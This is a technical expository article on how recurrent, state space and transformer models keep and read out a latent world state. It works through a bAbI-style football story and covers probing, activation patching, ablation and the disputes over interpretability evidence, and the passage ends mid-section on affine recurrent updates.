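# How neural sequence models maintain and read out a latent world state

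## What a latent world state is and where a model can keep it

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in an ordered series of inputs, such as the words of a text or the moves of a game, and makes predictions as it goes. The best prediction often depends on facts that the latest input does not contain. For example, a list of chess moves never states where the pieces stand, but the legal next moves depend on their positions. The *latent world state* is the set of facts about the situation behind the sequence that matter for what comes next, whether or not the latest input mentions them. *State tracking* means keeping a correct record of these facts as events change them.

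Recurrent networks and state space models carry a fixed-size memory from one input to the next. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, keep a record of every input so far and read from it as needed. This difference affects where a model can store a world state and when it has to compute it.

### The football story

Much of the work on state tracking uses stories so simple that a short program can work out the right answer. Many of them come from bAbI, the collection of toy question-answering tasks in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). In one sample story, printed in *Reasoning in Vector Space* (2015), Mary gets a football in the kitchen, takes it to the garden, drops it there and leaves. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used a simulator that goes through such stories and records, after each sentence,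 where every person is, who holds every object and where every object is. For a five-sentence version of the story the record looks like this:

| Sentence | Mary's location | Holder of the football | Football's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mary goes to the kitchen. | kitchen | nobody | unknown |
| 2. Mary picks up the football. | kitchen | Mary | kitchen |
| 3. Mary walks to the garden. | garden | Mary | garden |
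| 4. Mary drops the football. | garden | nobody | garden |
| 5. Mary walks to the hallway. | hallway | nobody | garden |

Sentence 3 moves the football without mentioning it. Sentence 4 mentions the football and leaves it where it was. Sentence 5 has the same form as sentence 3, but this time the ball stays behind. Nothing in the wording of the two walking sentences accounts for the difference. The holder column does, and sentences 2 and 4 set that column. Liu writes the rule for the football's location $O_t$ after sentence $t$ in two cases:

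$$O_t = \begin{cases} \text{the holder's location at } t & \text{if somebody holds the football,} \\ O_{t-1} & \text{if nobody does.} \end{cases}$$

### Update and readout

Let $x_t$ be the input at step $t$, $s_t$ the state after that input, and $y_t$ the output. A model with a state does two computations at each step:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(s_t).$$

The *update* function $f$ takes the old state and the new input and returns the new state. In the table, it turns row 2 and the sentence "Mary walks to the garden" into row 3. The *readout* function $g$ extracts an answer or a prediction from the state, for instance by reading the football column. Training fixes both functions, and afterwards only $s_t$ changes as the model reads. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, that control theory has long described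 physical systems with a similar pair of equations. Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, also give the readout the current input, $y_t = g(s_t, x_t)$. This suits language models, which receive a question such as "Where is the football?" as another input.

The state has to contain whatever makes a difference to the future. Suppose Mary carries the football from the kitchen to the garden, or finds it in the garden and picks it up there. Both histories end with Mary in the garden holding the ball, and from then on the same things can happen to it. *Computational Mechanics* generalizes this into a definition in which two histories belong to the same state if and only if they give the same probability distribution over futures. What the state must contain therefore depends on which futures are possible. Some bAbI stories end with a question like "Where was the apple before the kitchen?",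 which can't be answered from a state that contains only current locations.

Updating a state can require more information than answering a question from it. The football's location is enough to answer "Where is the football?" after any sentence, but it is not enough to process sentence 3, because the update depends on who holds the ball. *Geometric State Space, Memory Representation and Architectures* (Xu and Wang, 2026) gives a mathematical case of the same gap. A layer called Intention answers queries with a fitted regression. The fitted coefficients are enough to answer the current query, but adding a data point generally requires the accumulated sums from which the coefficients were computed.

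A state that meets both demands can replace the history entirely. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states*, prove that if $s_t$ is enough to predict the next observation, and if $s_t$ and that observation together determine $s_{t+1}$, then $s_t$ is enough to predict the whole future. The state gives the distribution of the next observation, the observation gives the next state, and that state gives the distribution of the observation after it. Repeating this for $L$ steps gives

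$$P(x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+L} \mid s_t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} P(x_{t+j} \mid s_{t+j-1}),$$

and the inputs before $t$ no longer appear anywhere.

The theorem allows a model to discard the past but does not require it to, since the full history is itself a valid state, updated by appending each new input. In *Rethinking Selectivity in State Space Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also require an ideal state to contain as little information about the past as prediction allows. Ordinary training on prediction error does not enforce this, so they add a penalty to encourage it. On one forecasting benchmark, the error fell as they raised the penalty from zero, then rose again when the penalty began to remove useful information. This suggests that a state trained only for prediction keeps some information that makes its predictions worse.

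In the football story, the observer knows every relevant fact once Mary has the ball. When the observations leave the facts uncertain, the state is a probability distribution over the possibilities, called a *belief state*.

### A state that the model rewrites

In a recurrent network $s_t$ is a vector or matrix of fixed size, usually written $h_t$. The plainest version, which Xu and Wang give as their example, computes

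$$h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b),$$

where the matrices $W_h$ and $W_x$ and the vector $b$ come from training and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. The new vector takes the place of the old one. After five sentences or five thousand, the memory has the same size.

A state space model (SSM) drops the nonlinear function from this step, so that the state changes by a linear rule:

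$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

The matrix $A_t$ determines how much of the old state survives and how its parts mix, $B_t$ determines how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ maps the state to the output. In earlier SSMs such as S4, these matrices are the same at every step. Mamba, a more recent family, computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a step size from the current input. The step size also affects $A_t$, so the input influences how fast the old contents fade. As a result, some sentences can leave a much stronger trace in the state than others.

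When a model's state has a fixed size, the update determines what the state keeps before any question arrives. Park and Yang compare this with a driver who passes dozens of cars on the way to work and is then asked how many were red. The driver could have counted them if the question had come before the trip. They tested this on a small version of RWKV-7, a recurrent model, with a state of 16,384 numbers. The model read up to 1,024 random pairs of keys and values and then had to give the value for one key. When a cue before the list named that key, the model recalled 95 percent of the targets in the longest lists. It recalled 7.5 percent for keys that the cue had not named. A transformer recalled everything within its training length, with or without a cue. These figures come from one training run per model, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

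Recurrent models trained on ordinary text made much poorer use of such cues, even when their architecture could store information selectively. Of those Park and Yang tested, only RWKV-7 responded reliably, and mostly when the cue repeated a name or value word for word. Telling the largest version to *ignore* a person raised its recall of that person by 35 points, compared with 46 points for telling it to remember them.

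### A history that the model stores

A transformer cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector of numbers. A stack of *layers* processes these vectors. Llama-3-70B, a large language model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each layer reads the vector at a position and adds its result to it. The running sum is the *residual stream*, which *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), following earlier work, describes as a shared channel between the parts of the network. Among these parts, *attention* moves information from one position to another, and a small feedforward network works on each position separately.

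Attention works by lookup. At every layer, three learned matrices turn the vector at position $t$ into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The model compares the query with the keys of all positions up to $t$, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})},$$

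where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A token whose key matches the query closely contributes most of the result.

Later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, so the key and value of a past token never change. The software computes them once and stores them in the *KV cache*. Each new token attends to the stored entries, which avoids recomputing them (*Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, 2026). The cache grows with every token. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculates that Llama-3-70B needs 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens.

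In the football story, the cache therefore still holds separate entries for "picks up", "garden" and "drops" when the story ends. The architecture doesn't require the model to have computed by then that the ball is in the garden. The model can wait until a question arrives and combine the relevant entries at the question's last token. It can also compute the location earlier. By the full stop of sentence 3, the layers may already have attended back to the pickup and written "the football is in the garden" into the residual stream at that position. Keys and values computed from that vector then carry the conclusion into the cache, where later tokens can attend to it.

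A transformer that works early still cannot correct an old entry. Whatever the cache recorded about the kitchen in sentence 2 stays there, so the readout has to favour the newer record. Xu and Wang point out that shuffling the stored pairs of keys and values does not change the output of attention by itself. The entries themselves must therefore record that the drop came after the pickup, which transformers do by encoding each token's position.

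As Park and Yang note, the equation $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ still fits a transformer, but only if $s_t$ stands for the whole growing cache. In their survey of video models, Wang, Chen and colleagues call such architectures "stateless" and treat the full series of past observations as the state of large video generators. For language models, that label obscures the fact that the cache can contain conclusions the model has already computed, as well as the raw material. This is possible because the entries from deeper layers are computed from vectors that already include information from earlier tokens.

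Whether past entries stay separate is what divides the two kinds of storage, and it is possible to move from one to the other in small steps. *Linear attention* also computes a key and a value for each token, but adds their product to a single matrix instead of filing the pair. Mamba-2 does nearly the same. *ReplaySSM* (2026) gives its update rule, which for a memory matrix $M_t$ reads

$$M_t = \lambda_t M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top,$$

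where $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, makes older contributions fade. For the readout, the layer multiplies the matrix by the query, so that the output is $M_t q_t$. The query still retrieves values by their keys, but from a sum in which they overlap, and different histories can produce the same sum.

Several current designs fall between a fixed-size state and a cache that grows with the text. Hybrids such as Nemotron-H and Kimi K3 alternate recurrent layers with full attention, and according to *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) they still need a growing cache for the attention layers. *Key-Value Means* (2026) proposes a compressed memory whose size the designer can hold constant or let grow, for instance with the square root of the text's length.

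### Decoded, used, maintained

A model that correctly answers "the garden" may have kept a state up to date from sentence to sentence, or it may have searched the text after reading the question. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they look inside the network. They ask whether they can decode the state from the model's internal activations, whether the model uses that state to produce its output, and whether it maintains the state at each step or rebuilds it on demand.

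Decoding usually means training a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts a fact such as the football's location from the activations. A probe can succeed by working out the fact itself. Liu recovered object locations with 98.1 percent accuracy from a middle layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, using an elaborate probe that combined evidence across sentences and applied the carrying rule. The same type of probe reached 98.5 percent when Liu gave it only the input embeddings of each sentence, the vectors that stand for its words before the language model has processed them in context. Since the probe could do the tracking on its own, its success is no evidence that the language model had done any.

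Even a state that the network computes may have no influence on its output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a hypothetical network whose internal activations have two parts, with the state in one part and the later layers reading only the other. A probe would find the state, but erasing it would not change the output. To show that a network uses a state, researchers have to intervene, for example by *activation patching*, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run and checks whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues cite an early case in which a network trained on product reviews had a single neuron that tracked the writer's sentiment, and fixing its value made the network produce positive or negative text, depending on the value chosen. They warn that transformers may be harder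 to edit, because several layers can read and write the same information in the residual stream, so a change at one layer may not be enough.

The distinction between maintaining a world state and rebuilding it is older than the transformer. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) contrasted networks that reason while they read with networks that reason only when they have to answer. Its own network had a memory slot for each entity. In the paper's example of the intended behaviour, once the ball's slot records that Mary is carrying the ball, a sentence about Mary matches the slot's contents and can trigger an update, even if the sentence doesn't contain the word "ball".

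A recurrent model has to rewrite its state vector at every step, but that alone doesn't show that the vector holds a world state. It might hold a compressed transcript of recent events and leave the readout to infer where the ball is. For transformers, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, state the alternatives in testable form, using stories about objects in numbered boxes. If a model builds the state as it reads, some fixed-length vector should encode the contents of every box, whichever box the question names. If it assembles the state on demand, it should encode only the contents of the named box, and only once the question has identified that box. In the football story, the first hypothesis predicts that by the end of sentence 3, before any question about the ball, the model already encodes "garden" as the football's location.

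## Probes, decoders and edits: how an internal state is measured

To find out whether a model encodes "garden" by the end of sentence 3, a researcher runs it on thousands of stories without changing its weights. At one layer, the researcher saves the residual stream vector $h$ at the full stop of every sentence and pairs it with a simulator's label for that moment, such as "football: garden". The researcher then trains a probe to predict the label from the vector and measures the probe's accuracy on new stories.

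### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe computes

$$p(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $z$ is the football's location. Each row of the matrix $A$ belongs to one room. Its product with $h$, plus a constant from $b$, is that room's score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Each row is a direction in the space of activations, and a room scores highly when $h$ extends far along its direction. For a numerical variable one direction $w$ is enough, and the probe is $\varphi(h) = w \cdot h + b$.

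A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h))$, where $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. The extra layer lets the probe combine facts. Suppose $h$ encodes where Mary is, where John is, and who holds the football. A linear probe can read each of these, but in general it cannot look up the holder's location, because that requires using one fact to select another. A nonlinear probe can do this lookup and then output the football's location even if the model never computed it.

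Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. They also trained probes on a *control task*, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. ELMo could not represent these tags, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing them. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real tags and 92.8 percent on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 4.5 points for the nonlinear probe and 26.0 for the linear one. The nonlinear probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because it could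 come from the probe's greater ability to memorize.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps the probe memorize.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) object that control tasks are too artificial, because they always give a word like "love" the same tag when it can be a noun or a verb. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that they also recommend the most complex probe available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. That quantity is rarely interesting for world states. A bAbI story determines where everything is,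 so activations that preserve the text contain the full state, and a strong enough probe could extract it. It is more useful to know whether the model has already computed the state, which is a reason to prefer simple probes.

Control tasks need to be adapted for sequences, where information about position can improve a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gave all activations at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label. A control probe could then predict the labels only by recovering the position, and the real probe had to be more accurate than this control.

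### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even a probe without the capacity to memorize can score well if the correct state is easy to guess from the text. If characters in a story rarely pick anything up, predicting that every object stays where it started will usually be right. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) therefore compares its world-state probes with a "no change" baseline, which predicts that each entity ends in its initial state.

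Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns such comparisons into a scale. It uses $R^2$, the share of a variable's variance that a prediction accounts for. The *floor* is the best $R^2$ that a declared set of simple inputs allows. The *ceiling* is the best $R^2$ that the full input allows, and no probe can exceed it, because activations contain nothing about the variable that the input lacks. The gap between the two is the *headroom*, and a probe recovers the share

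$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which pools several studies of one effect. The model receives each study's estimate $x_i$ and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the model is not given. The correct weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, so the model has to infer $\tau^2$ from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights.

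The largest model's probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.64. The floor, computed from the sampling variances alone, was 0.01. The ceiling was 0.82, since a limited number of studies cannot pin down $\tau^2$ exactly. Therefore

$$U = \frac{0.64 - 0.01}{0.82 - 0.01} = 0.78,$$

and the probe recovered 78 percent of what there was to find.

Garg then gave the same model noisier studies. The probe's score fell to 0.40 and the model's prediction error rose at least twelvefold, which looks like a representation breaking down. But noisy studies also say less about $\tau^2$. The ceiling had dropped to 0.47 and the floor had risen to 0.09, so

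$$U = \frac{0.40 - 0.09}{0.47 - 0.09} \approx 0.82.$$

The model's activations held about the same share of the available information as before. The data had become less informative.

Headroom can disappear because the floor rises or the ceiling falls. If nobody in the football story ever carried anything, the ball's location would not depend on a holder, and the floor would rise to the ceiling because simple inputs would predict the location as well as the full story does. If the sentences read "Somebody walks to the garden", readers could no longer tell who took the ball where, and the ceiling would fall towards the floor. In either case, a probe score could be very weak evidence of tracking.

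Garg also computed floors for well-known probes of language models. For probes that predict the coordinates of places around the world from Llama-2's activations, the floor is an $R^2$ of 0.61, reached using only short letter sequences from the places' names. The published probes close 63 to 77 percent of the gap between that floor and a perfect score. For places within New York City, the published scores are 0.22 and 0.36 and the floor is 0.33, so they do not show that the model has a map of the city. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 94 to 98 percent, no better than a simple classifier given the text of the conversation. One early linear probe for Othello boards scored below its floor.

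A better text-only predictor would raise the floor and lower $U$, so Garg asks researchers to declare the floor's simple inputs before they look at the probe's score. Garg also had to assume a ceiling of 1 for most of the published language model probes, so those values of $U$ are approximate.

### Decoding a whole story

Liu's bAbI study shows how much difference the decoder can make. Liu ran stories through a frozen Qwen2.5-7B and saved the layer-14 vector at each sentence's final punctuation mark. The stories have four people, three objects and six rooms. Liu trained on 2,800 of them and tested on 1,200.

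The simplest decoders predict each object's location directly from the current sentence's vector. Others predict where each person is and who holds each object, then apply the carrying rule from the football story. Liu calls this approach compositional.

To connect the predictions from one sentence to the next, Liu used a *conditional random field* (CRF), a model that scores entire sequences of states. For Mary's location, a sequence of rooms $y_1, \dots, y_T$ gets the score

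$$\pi_{y_1} + u_1(y_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} \big[ B_t(y_{t-1}, y_t) + A_{y_{t-1}, y_t} + u_t(y_t) \big].$$

Here $\pi$ scores the starting room and $u_t$ scores each room given the vector for sentence $t$. The matrix $A$ holds a fixed score for every move from one room to another and for staying in the same room. $B_t$ adjusts these scores according to the current sentence, so that a move is likely when the sentence is about Mary walking but not when it is about John. The decoder picks the sequence of rooms with the highest total score.

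| What the decoder predicts | Network that reads each vector | Link between sentences | Accuracy for object locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object locations directly | linear | none | 42.0% |
| Object locations directly | one hidden layer | CRF with $A$ and $B_t$ | 51.5% |
| People and holders, then the rule | one hidden layer | none, apart from the rule | 46.2% |
| People and holders, then the rule | one hidden layer | CRF with $A$ only | 67.4% |
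| People and holders, then the rule | one hidden layer | CRF with $A$ and $B_t$ | 98.1% |
| People and holders, then the rule | one hidden layer | the same CRF, past sentences only | 97.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the event-conditioned scores $B_t$. Without any link between sentences, the decoder found the right room for people 50.9 percent of the time and the right holder 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 98.7 and 99.4 percent with the full CRF.

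The last row matters because a CRF that scores complete stories can use later sentences to correct earlier guesses. The version limited to the past keeps a running score for each room:

$$\alpha_t(j) = u_t(j) + \log \sum_i \exp\big[ \alpha_{t-1}(i) + A_{ij} + B_t(i,j) \big].$$

The decoder is itself a small recurrent model, which Liu trained on the correct locations. It computes new scores from the old scores and the new sentence, so it has the form $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, with the list of scores $\alpha_t$ as the state. It needs only a description of the current event from Qwen. If the vector for sentence 3 indicates that Mary walked to the garden, $B_t$ can favour every move that ends in the garden. After that, it can favour staying put until Mary moves again. The decoder can track the holder in the same way, and the carrying rule then gives the object's location.

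This explains why the decoder did as well with the input embeddings alone. That control sets the baseline on Garg's scale at 98.5 percent, and the score from layer 14 does not exceed it. The choice of language model also made little difference, since vectors from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave 98.0 percent, about the same as vectors from the one with seven billion. The 97.3 percent result shows that the decoder did not need to see later parts of the sequence, but it does not show whether the language model or the decoder tracked the state.

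The weak results in the table are more informative about Qwen. A memoryless probe that reads one vector can find a person's location only if the vector contains it, and this probe was correct about half the time. The vector at the full stop therefore does not seem to hold an easily readable record of where everyone is. That record could still exist in another layer or at other tokens, such as the people's names.

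### A decodable variable that the model ignores

A probe that passes all these controls may still have found a state that the model ignores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows that this can happen even in the *logits*, the scores a model computes for its possible answers. In its example, a model has to report whether a hidden variable $Z$ is 0 or 1, and it outputs the answer with the higher logit. The logit for answer 0 is always 0, and the logit for answer 1 is $Z - 2$, which is either −2 or −1. The model therefore always answers 0, even though a probe could recover $Z$ from the second logit.

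A probe can also detect information that is related to the variable but that the model needs for another purpose. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a model writes out steps before its final answer. Some probes can predict that answer from activations early in the reasoning, but the model may not have decided on it yet. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that the activations just before a candidate answer appears in the text must contain the information needed to write it. If that candidate turns out to be the final answer, the probe may have detected only the next word.

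### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a variable. In one version of the football story, the second sentence is "Mary picks up the football", and in another it is "Mary looks at the football". The third sentence is "Mary walks to the garden" in both. The ball ends up in the garden in the first version and stays in the kitchen in the second.

An activation patching experiment on this pair would have four steps:

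1. Run the first story and save the vector at the full stop of sentence 3, at some layer.
2. Run the second story, and replace the vector at the same layer and position with the saved one.
3. Let the model compute everything that depends on it, including its answer to "Where is the football?"
4. Measure how far the logit for "garden" has risen relative to the logit for "kitchen".

The third sentence is identical in both stories. If the patch makes the model answer "garden", the vector must have carried information about the ball from the earlier sentence, and the model must be able to use it. That information could be the ball's location, or only the fact that Mary is holding the ball.

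The direction of an activation patch determines what it tests. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is *necessary* to maintain it. Their example is a neuron that needs signals from both "Nobel" and "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output restores the behaviour, but restoring only one word's signal has no effect. Disrupting the neuron's output or either word's signal breaks the behaviour.

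A successful patch does not show that the model has only one way to produce the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling the patched component "the" mechanism, because other routes may also be sufficient. A failed patch can mislead too. If a model stores the football's location at sentence 3 but can also work it out again from the text when the question arrives, damaging the stored copy might leave the answer unchanged.

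The effect of one component can depend on the others. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard patching mixes a component's own effect with these interactions. In a well-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2, this hid some components and made others look too important.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a direct test for a pair of components. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the model's output, measured as a difference between two logits, when the first component takes the value $u$ and the second the value $v$, with 0 for their normal values. Then

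$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

is zero if the second component has the same effect whether or not the first has changed. Patching one component at a time does not provide all four measurements. When the first component changes, the second usually recomputes its own value, so the researcher has to hold it in place.

They applied the test to the same GPT-2 circuit. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the circuit supplies "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Some of its attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, copy a name to the output. Earlier heads steer them away from the name that appears twice. Changing an earlier head altered the copying head's effect by 2.62 percent of its typical size in the median run, though by much more in a few states. The usual assumption that effects carry over was therefore nearly right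 for this pair of components. However, the test held the copying head's output fixed, so it excludes any change that the earlier head would normally cause in that output.

### Editing along a probe's direction

Patching a full vector replaces everything in it, including facts that have nothing to do with the ball. A linear probe offers a narrower edit. If the probe reads $\varphi(h) = w \cdot h + b$ and the researcher wants it to read $z^*$, the smallest change that does this is

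$$h' = h + \frac{z^* - \varphi(h)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

The edit changes $h$ only along $w$. If the model's answer changes to match $z^*$, that direction influences the output.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, adds a step before the edit, which is to test whether the probe still works, without retraining, after the scene has changed. This test can reveal whether a probe that seems to read the position of the robot's target might instead be reading the position of a red mug, because the mug was the target in all the training examples.

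A good direction for reading a variable can be a poor one for changing it. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. A linear probe could tell whether one object was above another with 94 percent accuracy, but the model's own answers were right only 59 percent of the time. Editing the model's internal state along a direction for vertical position raised this to 79 percent. The same edit raised accuracy by almost as much when the image was replaced with a blank grey one, so the gain doesn't show that the model had started to use what it had computed from the image. The best direction for the probe also differed from the best direction for editing.

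An edit can also work where a decoder fails. A *function vector* is a vector that, when added to a model's activations, makes the model perform a task. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), one such vector made a Llama model name the capitals of countries with 88 percent accuracy. The *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate activation, could read the capital in only 5.6 percent of cases. The weakness of the logit lens may explain much of this gap. In a follow-up count cited by *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), only 5 of 72 combinations of task and model were cases where the vector worked but the logit lens and two stronger decoders all failed.

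An edit that has no effect is hard to interpret unless the researcher has shown that the method can work in that setting. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* includes edits that failed their own checks and draws no causal conclusion from them, positive or negative.

### Removing a variable

Ablation removes information from the internal state $h$. To remove a unit direction $d$, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h - (d \cdot h)\,d$, which has no component along $d$. Removing one direction is often not enough, because a second probe may find the same variable along another.

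In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on the internal states of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed the directions the probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

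| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Parts of speech are the clearest example of a property that BERT uses. Removing them lowered its word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. Phrase starts are easy to decode, but removing them did not reduce accuracy. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not predict the size of the drop.

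The row for grammatical relations shows the method's main weakness. The procedure removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions, and at that number even the random control lost nearly all its accuracy. The table's result for phrase starts comes from a test in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so BERT may use this information a little when the word is hidden.

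Newer methods remove less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, random removal did more damage than the original procedure, so the drop in performance was not evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with the newer methods. They still remove only what a linear probe can find, and they can also remove information about correlated variables. If Mary usually has the football, erasing the football's location may also erase some information about Mary's location.

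### Disputes over causal evidence

An edit creates activations that the model might never produce by itself. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such edits can create the illusion of a mechanism. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

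Now take a second input $x'$ and patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves the third unit out. The patch adds $(x' - x)/2$ to each of the first two units. The output becomes

$$2 \cdot \frac{x' - x}{2} + x = x',$$

exactly as if the researcher had patched the third unit. The experiment seems to locate the variable in two units that play no part in the network's normal operation. To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that cannot reach the output and patching again. If the effect shrinks a lot, they take it as a sign of the illusion.

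Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied this check to the third unit, which everyone agrees is the right answer. The effect shrank by 80 percent, so the check would reject that unit too. They also questioned the evidence from GPT-2, where the patches produced the expected answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases. They regard the toy example as a fact about how the network represents things, not an illusion.

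Wu and colleagues are right that the check is unreliable. But the patch in the toy network acts through a unit that stays at zero for every real input, which matters for understanding how the network normally computes its output. Patching the third unit alone also gives a combination that no input produces, $(x, 0, x')$. Only copying all three units gives a state that a real input can produce.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use such a full copy to evaluate *distributed alignment search*, a method that trains a direction to have the desired effect when patched. These learned directions often change the output more than copying the entire vector does. In one case, a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the whole review did.

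The reason is simple algebra. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' vectors and $r$ the gradient of the output, which gives its sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, copying the whole vector changes the output by $r \cdot \Delta$. For any direction $d$ of length 1,

$$r \cdot \Delta = (r \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta) + r \cdot \big(\Delta - (d \cdot \Delta)\, d\big).$$

The first term is the effect of copying only the part along $d$, and the second is the effect of copying the rest. Copying the part along $d$ can have a larger effect than copying everything only if copying the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network above, the best direction would move the output about 2.08 times as far as copying all three units. Training that rewards a larger effect will favor such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match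 the effect of the full copy just before the output, most of the excess disappeared. A learned direction with a very large effect is therefore no better evidence than one whose effect matches that of the full copy.

Causal experiments can have the same problem as powerful probes. Before patching, a researcher can apply a learned transformation to the activations to try to isolate the variable in its own coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that if this transformation can take any form, then under mild conditions any algorithm will match any network perfectly. It also reports nearly perfect matches for networks with random weights, which had not learned anything. Limiting the transformation to linear functions avoids this, but it assumes that models encode their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025)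 notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences break this assumption, but that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly. The linear restriction is therefore a reasonable default for language models, but in small recurrent networks it could hide a state that the network uses.

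## How recurrent models update a fixed-size state

Most recurrent layers in current language models update their state by a linear rule, as state space models do:

$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t).$$

The *transition matrix* $A(x_t)$ and the added term $B(x_t)$ depend on the current input but not on the current state. Such a rule is *affine* because of the added term.

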